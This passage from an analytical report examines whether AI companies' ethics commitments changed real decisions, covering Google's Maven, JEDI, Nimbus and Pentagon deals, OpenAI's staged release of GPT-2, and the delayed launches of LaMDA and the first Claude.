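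Google's chances look even worse in light of what happened to other bidders. In April 2019, the Pentagon eliminated Oracle and IBM because only Amazon and Microsoft had met JEDI's minimum requirements (Capaccio and Nix, 2019). Google could not have known this in October 2018, but it did know which certifications it lacked.

The headline figure of $10 billion greatly overstates what Google gave up by not bidding on JEDI. If Google put its chance of winning at 5%, which is only a guess, it expected roughly $500 million in revenue over ten years, or $50 million a year. That is a fifth of the annual figure in Black's email about Maven, and Google would have had to spend a good deal on the bid and on getting certified.

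The timing of Google's withdrawal does little to show whether its principles or its certifications led to the decision. Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, found it unclear why Google had waited until four days before the deadline. The Pentagon had issued its final requirements in July, so Google had had months to compare them with both its principles and its certifications. Detrick also mentions critics who asked why the same principles allowed Dragonfly, Google's project for a censored search engine in China. Their objection suggests that Google applied the principles selectively, though it doesn't show that they had no effect on the JEDI decision.

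The missing certifications would probably have stopped Google by themselves. Google's admission that it lacked them deserves more weight than its appeal to principle, because companies like to give flattering reasons for their decisions. So by the strict counterfactual standard, the principles probably didn't constrain this decision either.

The best counterargument is that Google might have tried harder to qualify if it had wanted the work. A year earlier, Black had been delighted by how fast certification was moving. By May 2018, a spokesman would not tell Bergen whether Google would seek certification for classified projects. If Google stopped pursuing certification because of its principles, or because of the protest behind them, then its scruples were part of the reason it lacked the certifications. That's possible, but there is no public record of why they were still missing in October.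 An internal message showing that Google decided on ethical grounds not to pursue them would change the verdict.

### What nonrenewal ended

Google served out the Maven contract, but reports disagree about when it expired. The Associated Press (2018), in *Reports: Google won't renew Pentagon contract to use AI*, gave the end of 2019, which is almost certainly a mistake. According to the Bloomberg report in ITPro Today's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* (2018), Greene told staff that the 18-month contract "ends in March of 2019", which fits a September 2017 start.

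Google's work on Maven continued for more than nine months after it announced it would leave the project. Under Google's internal timeline, Air Force analysts were to start testing the product in June 2018. Over that year Maven spread to more than 60 sites, including at least eight in Afghanistan, where Google's algorithms supported the project until the contract ended.

Another company then took over. In an email that The Intercept obtained, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that the new contractor, which he did not name, would run some of its Maven work on Google's ordinary cloud. It would use the "basic compute service" and not Google's AI products. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved this. They had some basis, because the AI Principles distinguish between supplying general-purpose tools and developing custom ones. But the arrangement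 meant Google might still earn money from Maven, and Walker did not explain how the company would be paid.

Google's decision not to renew the contract therefore ended little beyond its own engineering work for Maven. Cukor turned to the data company Palantir for the map-like display he had wanted from Google. Palantir's version grew into the Maven Smart System, which every US combatant command was using by 2026. The Maven team also kept using the algorithms Google had supplied, which a different company maintained. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its work on Maven.

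## What Google's AI Principles blocked and allowed, 2018 to 2026

From June 2018 to February 2025, Google applied its AI Principles to thousands of products and deals. These routine decisions test the principles better than Maven or JEDI, because the rules already existed and few of the decisions provoked public protest. Google's reviewers turned down some work it could have sold. But in the same years Google agreed to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, and in 2025 it deleted its exclusions on weapons and surveillance.

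### How a review worked

Six months after publishing the principles, Google described three levels of review. A team that included social scientists, ethicists and human rights specialists made the initial assessment, senior experts from across the company advised, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases. By then Google had carried out more than 100 reviews, and most of the projects had passed.

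By 2022 a review could end in approval, approval with conditions or refusal, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*. Reviewers often told a team to test its product with people from varied backgrounds or to publish documentation of the model. The post gives no count of refusals, so outsiders can't use it to judge how strict the reviewers were.

*At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires 'Iced Tea' and 'Lemonaid'* (Kahn, 2022) describes Google Cloud's own two committees. Iced Tea examined building blocks that Google might sell to many customers, while Lemonaid examined systems that a single customer wanted Google to build.

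All these reviewers worked for Google. The company also announced an external advisory group but dissolved it about a week later, in April 2019, because employees objected to one of its members, Vox reported at the time.

### What the reviewers stopped

In December 2018 Kent Walker wrote on Google's blog that Google Cloud would not offer general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". The service would have let other companies build face recognition into their own software. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) says Google made this choice "despite potential business opportunities". Amazon was already selling such a service, so Google was probably giving up sales. But Google also got some publicity from the refusal, since Walker contrasted Google with "some other companies" in a post promoting its charitable work in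 Asia. Google also had a reputation to protect, because its photo-labelling software had once labelled Black people as gorillas.

A lending project that Google turned down in 2020 is more persuasive evidence. A financial firm wanted Google Cloud to build an AI system to help it decide whom to lend to. According to the Reuters report in Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold. The Lemonaid committee's members, about 20 in all, voted unanimously against the project. The committee concluded that a system trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination by race and gender. It also barred all other creditworthiness deals until researchers had made progress on the problem.

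This refusal is probably the clearest case of the principles constraining Google. Google's salespeople wanted the business, and the committee that stopped them existed to apply the principles. Reuters got the story from Google's own ethics managers, who had an interest in showing that the process worked, but the committee's policy told sales staff to stop pursuing a market, and an internal instruction like that is harder to dismiss as publicity. Google might still have refused without the principles, since lawyers also worry about discriminatory lending.

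Google's company-wide council also held back new services that infer emotions from faces, partly because facial expressions mean different things in different cultures. In 2021 Iced Tea began reviewing a service Google had released in 2015 to sort photos into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. Google Cloud also declined to build a system that would judge helpline callers' stress from their breathing and tone of voice.

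Microsoft and IBM were making similar choices. Microsoft spent more than two years debating its voice-copying software before releasing it with restrictions, and IBM refused to customise facial recognition to spot fevers and face coverings during the pandemic. So a company didn't need Google's principles to turn down work like this. However, both rivals had set up their own ethics committees, so their choices don't show what a company with no commitment would have done.

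In 2022 Google reviewed Imagen, a model that generates images from text. At first Google did not let even its own testers generate pictures of people, and they complained because competitors' models allowed it. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) explains that Google then relaxed the rule but did not release Imagen to the public, partly because the model favoured lighter skin and stereotyped professions by gender. Imagen also drew people badly, so some of the delay could have been because the model was not ready.

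Google based most of these refusals on the principles' objective of avoiding unfair bias. Only facial recognition was obviously connected to the list of four excluded applications, through its surveillance exclusion. The public record is therefore better evidence that Google applied its general objectives than that it ever turned down a sale because of the list.

### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* puts its value at $1.2 billion. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the customers include Israel's military and its top weapons manufacturers.

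Israel's finance ministry said in 2021 that the contract barred Google and Amazon from shutting off services or denying them to particular government bodies. The Guardian reported in 2025 that the companies could not restrict Israel's use of their services even if that use violated their terms of service.

Before Google signed its contract with Israel, its lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants warned that its services could be linked to human rights violations, The New York Times reported in December 2024. In 2025, The Intercept reported on an internal document containing a further warning that Google would have very limited insight into how Israel used the services.

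Google maintained that Nimbus was not intended for sensitive weapons or intelligence work. The wording of the AI Principles made that defence possible because the exclusions on weapons and human rights applied to a technology's purpose, and a cloud platform has no single purpose. Google's reviewers could refuse a stress detector for a call centre because they knew exactly what it was for, but when the company sold general tools to a military, it could hardly see how the military used them.

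The Pentagon also became a major cloud customer while the exclusions were in force. In December 2022 it divided the contract that replaced JEDI, worth up to $9 billion, among Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Google had been open to a split contract in 2018.

Employees protested against Nimbus, as they had against Maven. This time Google fired staff after sit-ins in 2024, according to *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS). If it was really staff who enforced the principles in 2018, they had lost much of that power by 2024.

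### DeepMind's condition of sale

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, reportedly had an older and stricter promise. According to TIME, its leaders got Google to agree that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. Neither side has published the terms, so it is unclear whether anyone could have enforced them in court.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking more independence from Google, including a nonprofit-like legal structure. Independence might have let DeepMind hold Google to the condition, but the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In 2023, Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, and the combined unit built Gemini, which Google sells to businesses and governments.

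It is hard to find a decision that the condition changed. DeepMind did not join Maven, but neither did Google Brain, which had no known similar condition.

In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts. According to TIME, which reported the letter that August, the employees considered such work contrary to DeepMind's mission and to the AI Principles. They asked managers to investigate military use of Google's cloud, cut off military users and create a body to prevent such use in future. Four people who knew about the letter told TIME that Google had not responded meaningfully.

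### The 2025 rewrite

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the principles with a version that does not list any applications Google will refuse to build. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and still ran it, signed the announcement with James Manyika, a senior vice president. They gave global competition in AI as a reason and argued that companies and governments should work together on AI that "supports national security". The new version keeps commitments to human oversight and to alignment with international law and human rights.

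The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied the next day in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). The group called the new commitments imprecise and urged Google to "prioritize preventing harm over profit". It also noted that President Trump had just overturned the previous administration's order on AI safety.

The exclusions probably lasted so long because they restricted Google very little. Google could still sell cloud services to armies, and it interpreted the exclusions itself. By 2025 they looked more restrictive, because the government wanted general-purpose AI models for a wide range of military work and Google was preparing to supply them. In 2018 Google had cited missing certifications as a reason not to bid for JEDI. In May 2025 Google Cloud announced that it was authorised to handle classified defense data on some of its systems,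 and that customers could use Gemini at the secret and top secret levels, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Google's decision to delete the list is weak evidence that the list had been constraining it. A company has little reason to remove a rule that never gets in its way, especially when removing it will bring bad publicity. Google's lawyers could have argued that the old wording allowed the contracts it wanted, but the fear of looking hypocritical could still have constrained the company.

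### The Pentagon agreements

Five months after the rewrite, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, about 13 times what Google had expected from its first Maven deal. Contract records in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) show that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting". Google's old ban on weapons might have covered some of these prototypes, depending on each one's main purpose.

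In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff that runs on Gemini. Its daily users rose from 80,000 at launch to 1.5 million by June 2026, according to Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026).

Google extended its work to classified networks in April 2026, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over use limits. The government has not released the terms. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, which relies on a report in The Information, says they allow "any lawful government purpose". The agreement states that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Under the agreement, Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

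Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks that "not intended for" has no legal force, so the Pentagon would not breach the contract by ignoring it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily mean that a person is involved between choosing a target and firing. But the BBC described these clauses as limits on what the Pentagon may do. If the reported wording is accurate, Bullock's reading seems more likely to be right, and the clauses are much weaker than the 2018 exclusions.

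Google defended the agreement as a responsible way to support national security. In The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*, a spokesperson said Google was providing access to its commercial models and would not do custom development. Google had made a similar distinction in 2018, when it let Maven's new contractor use its ordinary cloud. But a general-purpose model can analyse intelligence or help plan an attack without custom work, so refusing custom development now rules out much less military use.

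On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees, many from DeepMind, sent Sundar Pichai a letter urging him to refuse. They argued that Google could not know how the military used its models on classified networks. Unlike in 2018, Google did not back down. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. He resigned in June. A Google director also left that month, saying management had "lost its moral compass", Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October.

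*Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, in Financial Express, reports that Google told the BBC it still checks public-sector contracts against its AI principles. At least one refusal supports this. Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, then withdrew even though its submission had been successful. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but records that Bloomberg reviewed show that it withdrew after an internal ethics review. Google did not claim credit for the refusal, which makes the ethical explanation more credible, though the reviewers may also have feared another staff revolt. Google could still turn down a weapons project after deleting its ban on weapons, but its staff no longer had a published ban to cite if it accepted another.

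## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, 2019

Google's principles were mostly about what customers could do with its AI, while OpenAI's Charter also dealt with what the company would publish. In February 2019, less than a year after writing the Charter, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. It released larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full model in November. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so commercial motives are easier to rule out here than in most later cases.

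A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 was trained on 8 million web pages found through links that Reddit users had upvoted. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given the opening of a news story, GPT-2 could continue it coherently for a page or more. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

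OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

To justify this, OpenAI quoted its Charter's prediction that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and wrote that GPT-2 might represent "the early beginnings of such concerns". In the same sentence, the Charter also predicts that sharing research on safety, policy and standards will become more important.

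The Charter's prediction that OpenAI would publish less qualifies a promise to provide public goods, which at the time included publishing most of its research. The prediction set no rules for which models to withhold or how to decide, so OpenAI could have released GPT-2 in full without breaking any promise in that passage.

OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment, admitted that the decision might be wrong, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped that withholding the model would at first limit how many organisations did so, which would give the field time to discuss the implications. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

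### Four sizes in nine months

In February OpenAI gave no plan for releasing the larger versions. In May it introduced the term "staged release" for the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each stage to study the effects. OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), gives the following timeline.

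| 2019 | Parameters in the newly released model | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector, an updated report |

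OpenAI gave four outside institutions access to the larger models before the public had them. Cornell University studied whether people believed the output, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use the models. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting generated text. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, partners could not use the model commercially or pass it on. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and show it any manuscript 30 days before submission. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

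An arrangement like this can discourage criticism, because researchers may worry about losing early access if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets access.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell credibility studies. In the first, a person picked out the most readable of GPT-2's articles. In an August post, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found such articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI said results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it released the 774-million-parameter model in the same post.

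The second study, in October, had no human editor. Each of the three larger GPT-2 models wrote 300 stories, all starting from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a score out of 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, although Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more respondents. Some readers noticed errors and explained them away, and none said they thought a story had no human author.

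In November, OpenAI cited the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. That argument is sensible for the last step, but the largest measured increase in credibility came with the model OpenAI released in August. Comparing each model only with the one before can justify a whole series of releases, even if the total increase in risk is large. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with Chinese models in 2025 had the same weakness.

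OpenAI's detection research was less reassuring. In May it published a simple detector that was 88% accurate on text from the smallest model but only 74% accurate on text from the full model, where guessing would have been 50% accurate. By November a better detector was right about 95% of the time. OpenAI did not consider this enough, and had estimated in August that a working system might need 99.9% or more. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, a website with a million human-written posts a day would flag 50,000. Attackers could also retrain GPT-2 to make its text harder to detect. When OpenAI retrained it on Amazon reviews, one detector's accuracy fell to 76%.

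To look for misuse, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, and a small number of explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to carry them out. Most posters showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to media attention after the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have caused some of the interest. They acknowledged that monitoring forums would probably miss states and sophisticated criminals. Monitoring also could not show how people would misuse the full model, because the public did not yet have it.

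### The replications

By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a language model as large as the full GPT-2. Two student projects show how difficult this was.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. Google donated the computing for the main training run, which took about a week. Leahy announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

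Leahy changed his mind after talking to other researchers. By then he had also learned, with OpenAI's help, that his model was much worse than GPT-2. In *Addendum* he compared the two on three standard tests of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. His model scored 43.79 on one test, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2, and 109.47 on another, compared with 8.63. He thought his model might be weaker than even the smallest one OpenAI had released. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but had to guess at training details the company had not published.

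Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, succeeded in copying GPT-2 after OpenAI's August release. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided. Gokaslan and Cohen adapted the code for Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and collected their own web pages. Their model scored similarly to GPT-2 on most tests, and they published the weights. They argued that withholding GPT-2 was pointless if two beginners could copy it, and that defenders needed large models to detect fake text.

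Their success weakens the case for withholding the model, but Leahy's failure suggests that copying it was harder than they implied. OpenAI kept a model of this size from the public for at least six months. A spammer could not count on free computing from Google, and $50,000 would have been a large bill for a program that still wrote unreliable text, though a government could easily have paid it. This fits OpenAI's conclusion that staged release mainly affects attackers with low or moderate skills and resources.

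Withholding GPT-2 also influenced other developers. Grover's researchers initially withheld its larger versions, and the software company Hugging Face chose not to release a large conversational model based on GPT-2. Staged release depends on keeping the weights secret between stages. When Stability AI tried it with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the weights leaked 12 days after the company first gave the public hosted access, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

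### The objections

Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision. A day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised complaints from academics who work on language that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only to attract media attention. In a tweet collected by Packt Hub, the AI researcher Mark Riedl called the decision "a win-win-win for OpenAI". He wrote that the work was good but that withholding the model inflated its importance, stopped others from checking it and let OpenAI talk about saving the world.

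The charge of seeking publicity is hard to refute, because OpenAI did benefit, and its announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. But if OpenAI had only wanted headlines, it could have stopped in February. Instead, it spent the following months negotiating legal agreements, paying for detection research and publishing findings that made its detectors look inadequate. Its claims were also more modest than some of the coverage suggested. OpenAI had said it was unsure, but a typical headline, in The Next Web, was *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

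Anima Anandkumar, another AI researcher, told OpenAI that its decision was the "opposite of open" and made research harder to reproduce. She was right about reproducibility, as Leahy's guesswork shows. Gokaslan and Cohen repeatedly tried to contact GPT-2's creators for details, without success. OpenAI reduced the damage by publishing about 250,000 samples from each model size in May, which let others train detectors without the full weights. But only the partners could retrain the full model to see how an attacker might evade those detectors.

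The objection that OpenAI exaggerated the danger looks stronger in hindsight. OpenAI's main reply was that researchers needed to practise handling risky publications before they built something more dangerous. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on similar grounds. If that was the purpose, GPT-2 could be worth withholding even if it was not very dangerous. But the exercise burdened researchers, most of whom had not agreed to it.

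### Did the Charter change the decision?

The Charter predated GPT-2, and OpenAI cited it on the day it announced that it would withhold the trained model. Other labs usually shared their trained models, so this decision departed from normal practice. OpenAI is also unlikely to have withheld the model because it wasn't ready, since it had already evaluated the model and was happy to show examples of its writing.

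OpenAI lost some goodwill among researchers by withholding GPT-2, but no sales. The decision may even have helped the company financially. Its new for-profit arm received an initial $1 billion from Microsoft, according to The Fletcher School. A reputation for building powerful models would have helped attract that money, although there is no public evidence that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for this reason.

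How the restraint ended is moderately good evidence that it was sincere. OpenAI returned to the subject after six months, as promised, and said it expected to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the August model changed its mind. Other developers released larger models that autumn, but OpenAI kept to its staged plan, saying it wanted to give the field a complete test case. Competition still mattered, since OpenAI had listed the likelihood of replication among its reasons for the May release. OpenAI had never set a level of risk that would stop a release, so outsiders could not check whether GPT-2 was below it. No one could have forced OpenAI to keep withholding the model.

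Without concern about misuse, OpenAI would most likely have published the full model in February. It is much less clear that the Charter changed the decision, because it had only predicted that such concerns would arise. The same staff could have withheld GPT-2 without that prediction, though it made the decision easier to defend. No internal record that could settle the question is public.

### From withheld weights to paid access

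In June 2020 OpenAI began offering access to GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an API, a service that lets customers' software send requests to a model on OpenAI's computers. Keeping the weights let OpenAI monitor users and cut off those who broke its rules, which would have been impossible if they had their own copies. OpenAI could also charge for access. From then on, it had both safety and commercial reasons to keep the weights private, so its refusal to release them is poor evidence of a commitment.

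In an OpenAI report in November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues warned that because convincing text was hard to produce in bulk, someone had an incentive to build a public API, which could let unskilled people misuse the technology. They called this "a substantial threat". Seven months later, OpenAI launched its own commercial API, though with controls on its use.

The feared wave of misuse did not appear during GPT-2's staged release, and the model soon became unremarkable. Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024) describes software that trains the smallest version for $20. Jack Clark signed the February announcement alongside Dario and Daniela Amodei and later co-founded Anthropic with them. In an essay discussed in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark revisited the decision and compared predicting AI risks to trading in financial markets, where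 a person can be right about what will happen and wrong about when. Labs still withhold models over concerns about misuse, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

OpenAI has changed its account of GPT-2's staged release. In a 2025 post on safety, it cited the decision as an example of caution "disproportionate" to a system's apparent power. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, accused the company of rewriting GPT-2's history "in a concerning way". In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that it would be dangerous to dismiss the decision as silly without understanding exactly why it was a mistake. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, still called the concern about releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment",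 its policy of releasing successive systems and learning from their use.

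## Claude and LaMDA held back in 2022

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google and Anthropic already had chatbots that they had kept from the public. Google's was called LaMDA, and two researchers who had pushed for its release had left the company in frustration. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022. By the end of March 2023, both companies had a chatbot on the market. Competition clearly affected the timing, but the two companies gave different reasons for waiting, and a rival's launch weakens Google's reasons more than Anthropic's.

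### Why Google kept LaMDA back

LaMDA began as a side project by Daniel De Freitas, a YouTube engineer who wanted to build a chatbot that could hold a convincing conversation, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023. Its builders wanted to release the chatbot, then called Meena, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, said Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the AI Principles' standards of safety and fairness.

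Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT, then joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to let outside researchers use it and to build it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. Later they asked Google to offer a public demonstration. Google experimented with LaMDA in Assistant but did not release it. Pichai personally asked the two men to stay, without promising a release, and they left in late 2021 to found Character, a chatbot company. Character released its product to the public within about a year. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

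Google's caution therefore drove employees away well before ChatGPT came out. Their departures show that some well-informed people thought LaMDA was ready for the public, although people who build a product tend to be optimistic about it. A Google spokesman replied that there is a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product that people can safely use every day. Google also lost people who thought it was being careless. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, said Google fired her in late 2020 after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of models like LaMDA. Google denied firing her and said the research wasn't rigorous enough.

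Some evidence of Google's reasoning predates ChatGPT. About four weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that the company did not want people to mass-produce AI content without any controls. He said it would not "be responsible for us to be the people driving that" (O'Brien, 2023, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT*). Ghahramani had reason to make Google sound responsible to a journalist, but he was not making an excuse for losing to ChatGPT, which had not yet launched.

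At a company meeting in December, staff asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Pichai and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, replied that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, which relays a CNBC report. Google worried that its chatbot would give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong.

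Google's concern about wrong answers was plainly both ethical and commercial. Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, and people use a search engine because they trust its results. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* attributed the delay to Google's care for its business, reputation and customer relationships. By 2022 those commercial motives would probably have been enough to delay a release even without the AI Principles. The principles may have mattered more when Google's leaders turned down even a limited release of Meena, but that account depends largely on Nemade. Google said only that it had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years.

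### How Google came to release Bard

Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, describes how Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding the AI Principles that month that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored its products on several measures of readiness for release. They would still have to score 100% on child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness, which meant reducing bias.

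Google announced Bard, a chatbot that used some of LaMDA's technology, on 6 February 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that a demonstration video contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet's shares fell sharply. Inside the company, an employee posted a message that began "Bard is worse than useless", and nearly 7,000 people viewed it. Another tester found that Bard's instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash.

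In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. Gennai said she had added to the team's list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to the public the same month.

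Gennai's remark about fairness is some of the best evidence that the AI Principles had been slowing Google down. At an internal meeting, she suggested a lower standard so that Google could release products faster. But Google lowered the standard within weeks of a competitor's launch.

The way Google ended its restraint fits concern for its reputation better than commitment to its principles. ChatGPT reduced the risk to Google's reputation, because millions of people were now using a chatbot that made mistakes, but it didn't make Google's own chatbot safer or fairer. According to the employees, Google's leaders thought the public might forgive the shortcomings of products they called "experiments". If safety and fairness had been decisive, Google should have waited until its reviewers were satisfied, but some of them weren't when it released Bard.

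### Anthropic's account of the first Claude

In 2022, Anthropic was a start-up of about 50 people with no search business to protect. After training the first Claude that spring, it decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic explained this decision in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. By then it had begun to deploy Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller".

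Anthropic gave that explanation at the end of a passage about why it generally did not publish research on making models more capable. It did not want to speed up progress in capabilities, and it aimed to be careful about demonstrating them. Anthropic did not directly mention a race there, but elsewhere in the post it warned that rapid progress could trigger competitive races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems. Together, these passages suggest Anthropic thought an impressive public Claude would encourage other developers to hurry.

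In *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, a 2024 profile for TIME, Perrigo reports that Dario Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Amodei said of holding Claude back, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but added that it was "not totally clear-cut". On a podcast in February 2026, he said Anthropic had feared that releasing Claude would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He said Anthropic could release its own chatbot once another company had done so, and that "probably the world gained a few months", as quoted by NDTV.

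His estimate depends on when Claude could have gone on sale. Perrigo dates the decision to the summer, when Anthropic had just finished training the chatbot, about three months before ChatGPT was released. If the spring version was already good enough to sell, the gap was closer to six months. Both figures hold only if a chatbot from a little-known start-up would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did.

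Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei said the company "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". It is less clear how large a loss he expected at the time. Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring "fame and fortune", but nobody had yet shown that millions of people would want to use a chatbot like Claude.

Anthropic later benefited from its restraint. According to Perrigo, many people concerned with AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety above money. Such a reputation helps a company recruit, and Jack Clark told Perrigo that Anthropic's essential bet was to show that "a safer technology makes more money". But Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced in 2022 that it was withholding Claude, whereas OpenAI had publicised its decision about GPT-2. Waiting until it was already deploying the model would have been an odd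 way for Anthropic to seek credit.

Anthropic's silence also meant it had made no public promise about Claude. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that would hurt the sender if it backed down. Anthropic could have changed its mind at any point in 2022 without looking hypocritical, so fear of embarrassment can't explain why it waited.

### Avoiding a race or catching up

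Amodei compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners do better if both stay silent than if both betray each other, but each does better by betraying the other. Two labs that can build a chatbot are in a similar position if they would prefer a slower race but each fears losing the market. A lab that waits alone gives up customers and delays the race only until a competitor releases its chatbot.

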